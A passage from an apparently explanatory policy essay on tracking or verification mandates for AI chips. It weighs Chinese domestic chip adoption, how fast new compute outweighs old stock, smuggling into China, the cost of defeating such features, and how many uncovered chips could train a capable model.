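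Chinese chips' share of their home market has since grown a lot, passing half by July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect the share to grow much more.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from fear of tracking. American export limits had made Nvidia's best chips unavailable and its weaker ones an unreliable purchase, which would have pushed buyers towards Huawei anyway. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, argues that China is likely to create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States sells, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Some Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips enough to smuggle them. The H20 affair is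 good evidence that a government can turn a suspected feature into a reason to buy domestic products, but we can learn little from it about what private buyers would choose on their own.

Buyers in other countries may be more like the customers the industry worries about. CSIS compares them with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets partly because they worry about US control through the aircraft's software. Those governments were also concerned about cost and wanted independence, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

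Buyers who wanted to switch to foreign chips would probably have few options. CSIS thinks chipmakers in Europe and Israel could benefit, but none of them is among the five largest designers. AMD and Google are American and would face the same export rule as Nvidia. That leaves Huawei, which IFP says cannot make enough chips even for China. Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. A mass move to foreign chips therefore seems unlikely this decade.

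### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

AI chips have one big advantage over cars and televisions as the subject of a mandate. The industry is growing so fast that older products soon provide only a small part of the total. If computing power doubles every *T* months, the chips made before a mandate hold at most

2^(−*t*/*T*)

of the total after *t* months. Their share will be somewhat lower if owners have retired some of them.

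The best current estimate of *T* is about nine months. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That figure covers only new chips, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, total computing power will grow at the same rate. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, covering the boom since 2022, implies a doubling time of seven months. The table compares these rates, and a more cautious doubling time of twelve months, with a car fleet in which owners replace 5% of vehicles a year.

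| | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles every 7 months | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Every 9 months | 40% | 16% | 2% |
| Every 12 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Car fleet replacing 5% a year | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Two years after a chip mandate, old chips would provide about a sixth of all computing power. By comparison, only about a quarter of European cars have the original eCall system eight years after eCall became compulsory.

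The calculation assumes that every new chip is covered. If only a fraction *c* of new computing power is covered, the uncovered share is

1 − *c* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*))

Suppose a rule covered every chip outside the United States, or 28% of new computing power. After two years, the uncovered share would be

1 − 0.28 × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 76%

and the true figure would be higher still, because some of that 28% consists of chips that China makes for itself. This would not matter much to a rule that only checks whether exports have stayed where they were sent. It would badly weaken one that aimed to limit how anyone in the world trains powerful models.

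A falling share also doesn't mean that old chips disappear. At the end of 2025 the world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, enough for 200 clusters of 100,000, the scale that developers were then using for leading models. Chips typically last three to six years, so those sold just before a rule in December 2027 could still be working in the early 2030s. They would also make up a larger share of the units than of the computing power. Individual chips have been getting about 1.6 times faster each year, so if total computing power grows 2.5 times a year, old chips would still be

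(1.6 / 2.5)² ≈ 41%

of all units after two years. An inspector who has to visit chips in person would care about that number more than the 16%.

Rapid growth also means that delay leaves many more chips uncovered. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering of computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. With a doubling time of nine months, the uncovered stock would quadruple during an 18-month development period and grow about 40-fold during a four-year one. Growth may well not last that long, but a simple feature that is ready now could cover far more chips than a better one that arrives in 2030.

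### Buyers who gain from defeating the feature

The five big cloud companies are like television owners, who gained nothing by disabling a tuner. They would gain little from hiding where their chips are, and could lose access to new ones if officials caught them. Smugglers are like the hauliers who tampered with tachographs, because their business depends on hiding where the chips are.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, about six times the $0.6 billion of exports to China that Malaysia recorded. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent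 reasons, but rarely by this much.

A smuggler can also spread the cost of an attack over many chips. Suppose it costs $1 million to develop a way to defeat the feature, and the method works on 10,000 chips that cost $25,000 each. The attack adds $100 per chip, or 0.4% of the price. A haulier with ten trucks could never justify spending $1 million to defeat their tachographs.

Ansari distinguishes commercial cheats from criminal groups and governments, and argues that no chip will resist all of them. The standard Ansari proposes is that tampering should leave evidence, as it does with the seals that international inspectors put on nuclear material. This is realistic for a declared data centre that inspectors can visit. It does less for chips in an undeclared building, where the only evidence may be that they have stopped responding. Chips can also stop responding for innocent reasons. CSIS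 points out that some honest operators keep their data centres offline for security and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

### When a few thousand chips matter

If a few thousand television sets had lacked a UHF tuner in 1970, a few thousand households would have missed some programmes, and the sets could not have been combined to do anything worse. AI chips differ because thousands of them can work together on one model.

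The European Union's AI Act gives a rough idea of how much they could do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 5,000 of them would reach the threshold in

10²⁵ / (5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds

or about 58 days. The leading developers are well past that level, and Ansari mentions a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, which would take the same chips 19 months. So 5,000 uncovered H100s would not produce a rival to the best models, but they could train a capable one or run copies of a model that somebody else had trained.

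Coverage that would count as excellent in another industry can leave that many chips out. Emergency calling is now in over 99.5% of new cars sold in Britain. A mandate that reached the same share of the 6 million chips Nvidia is making this year would miss up to 30,000.
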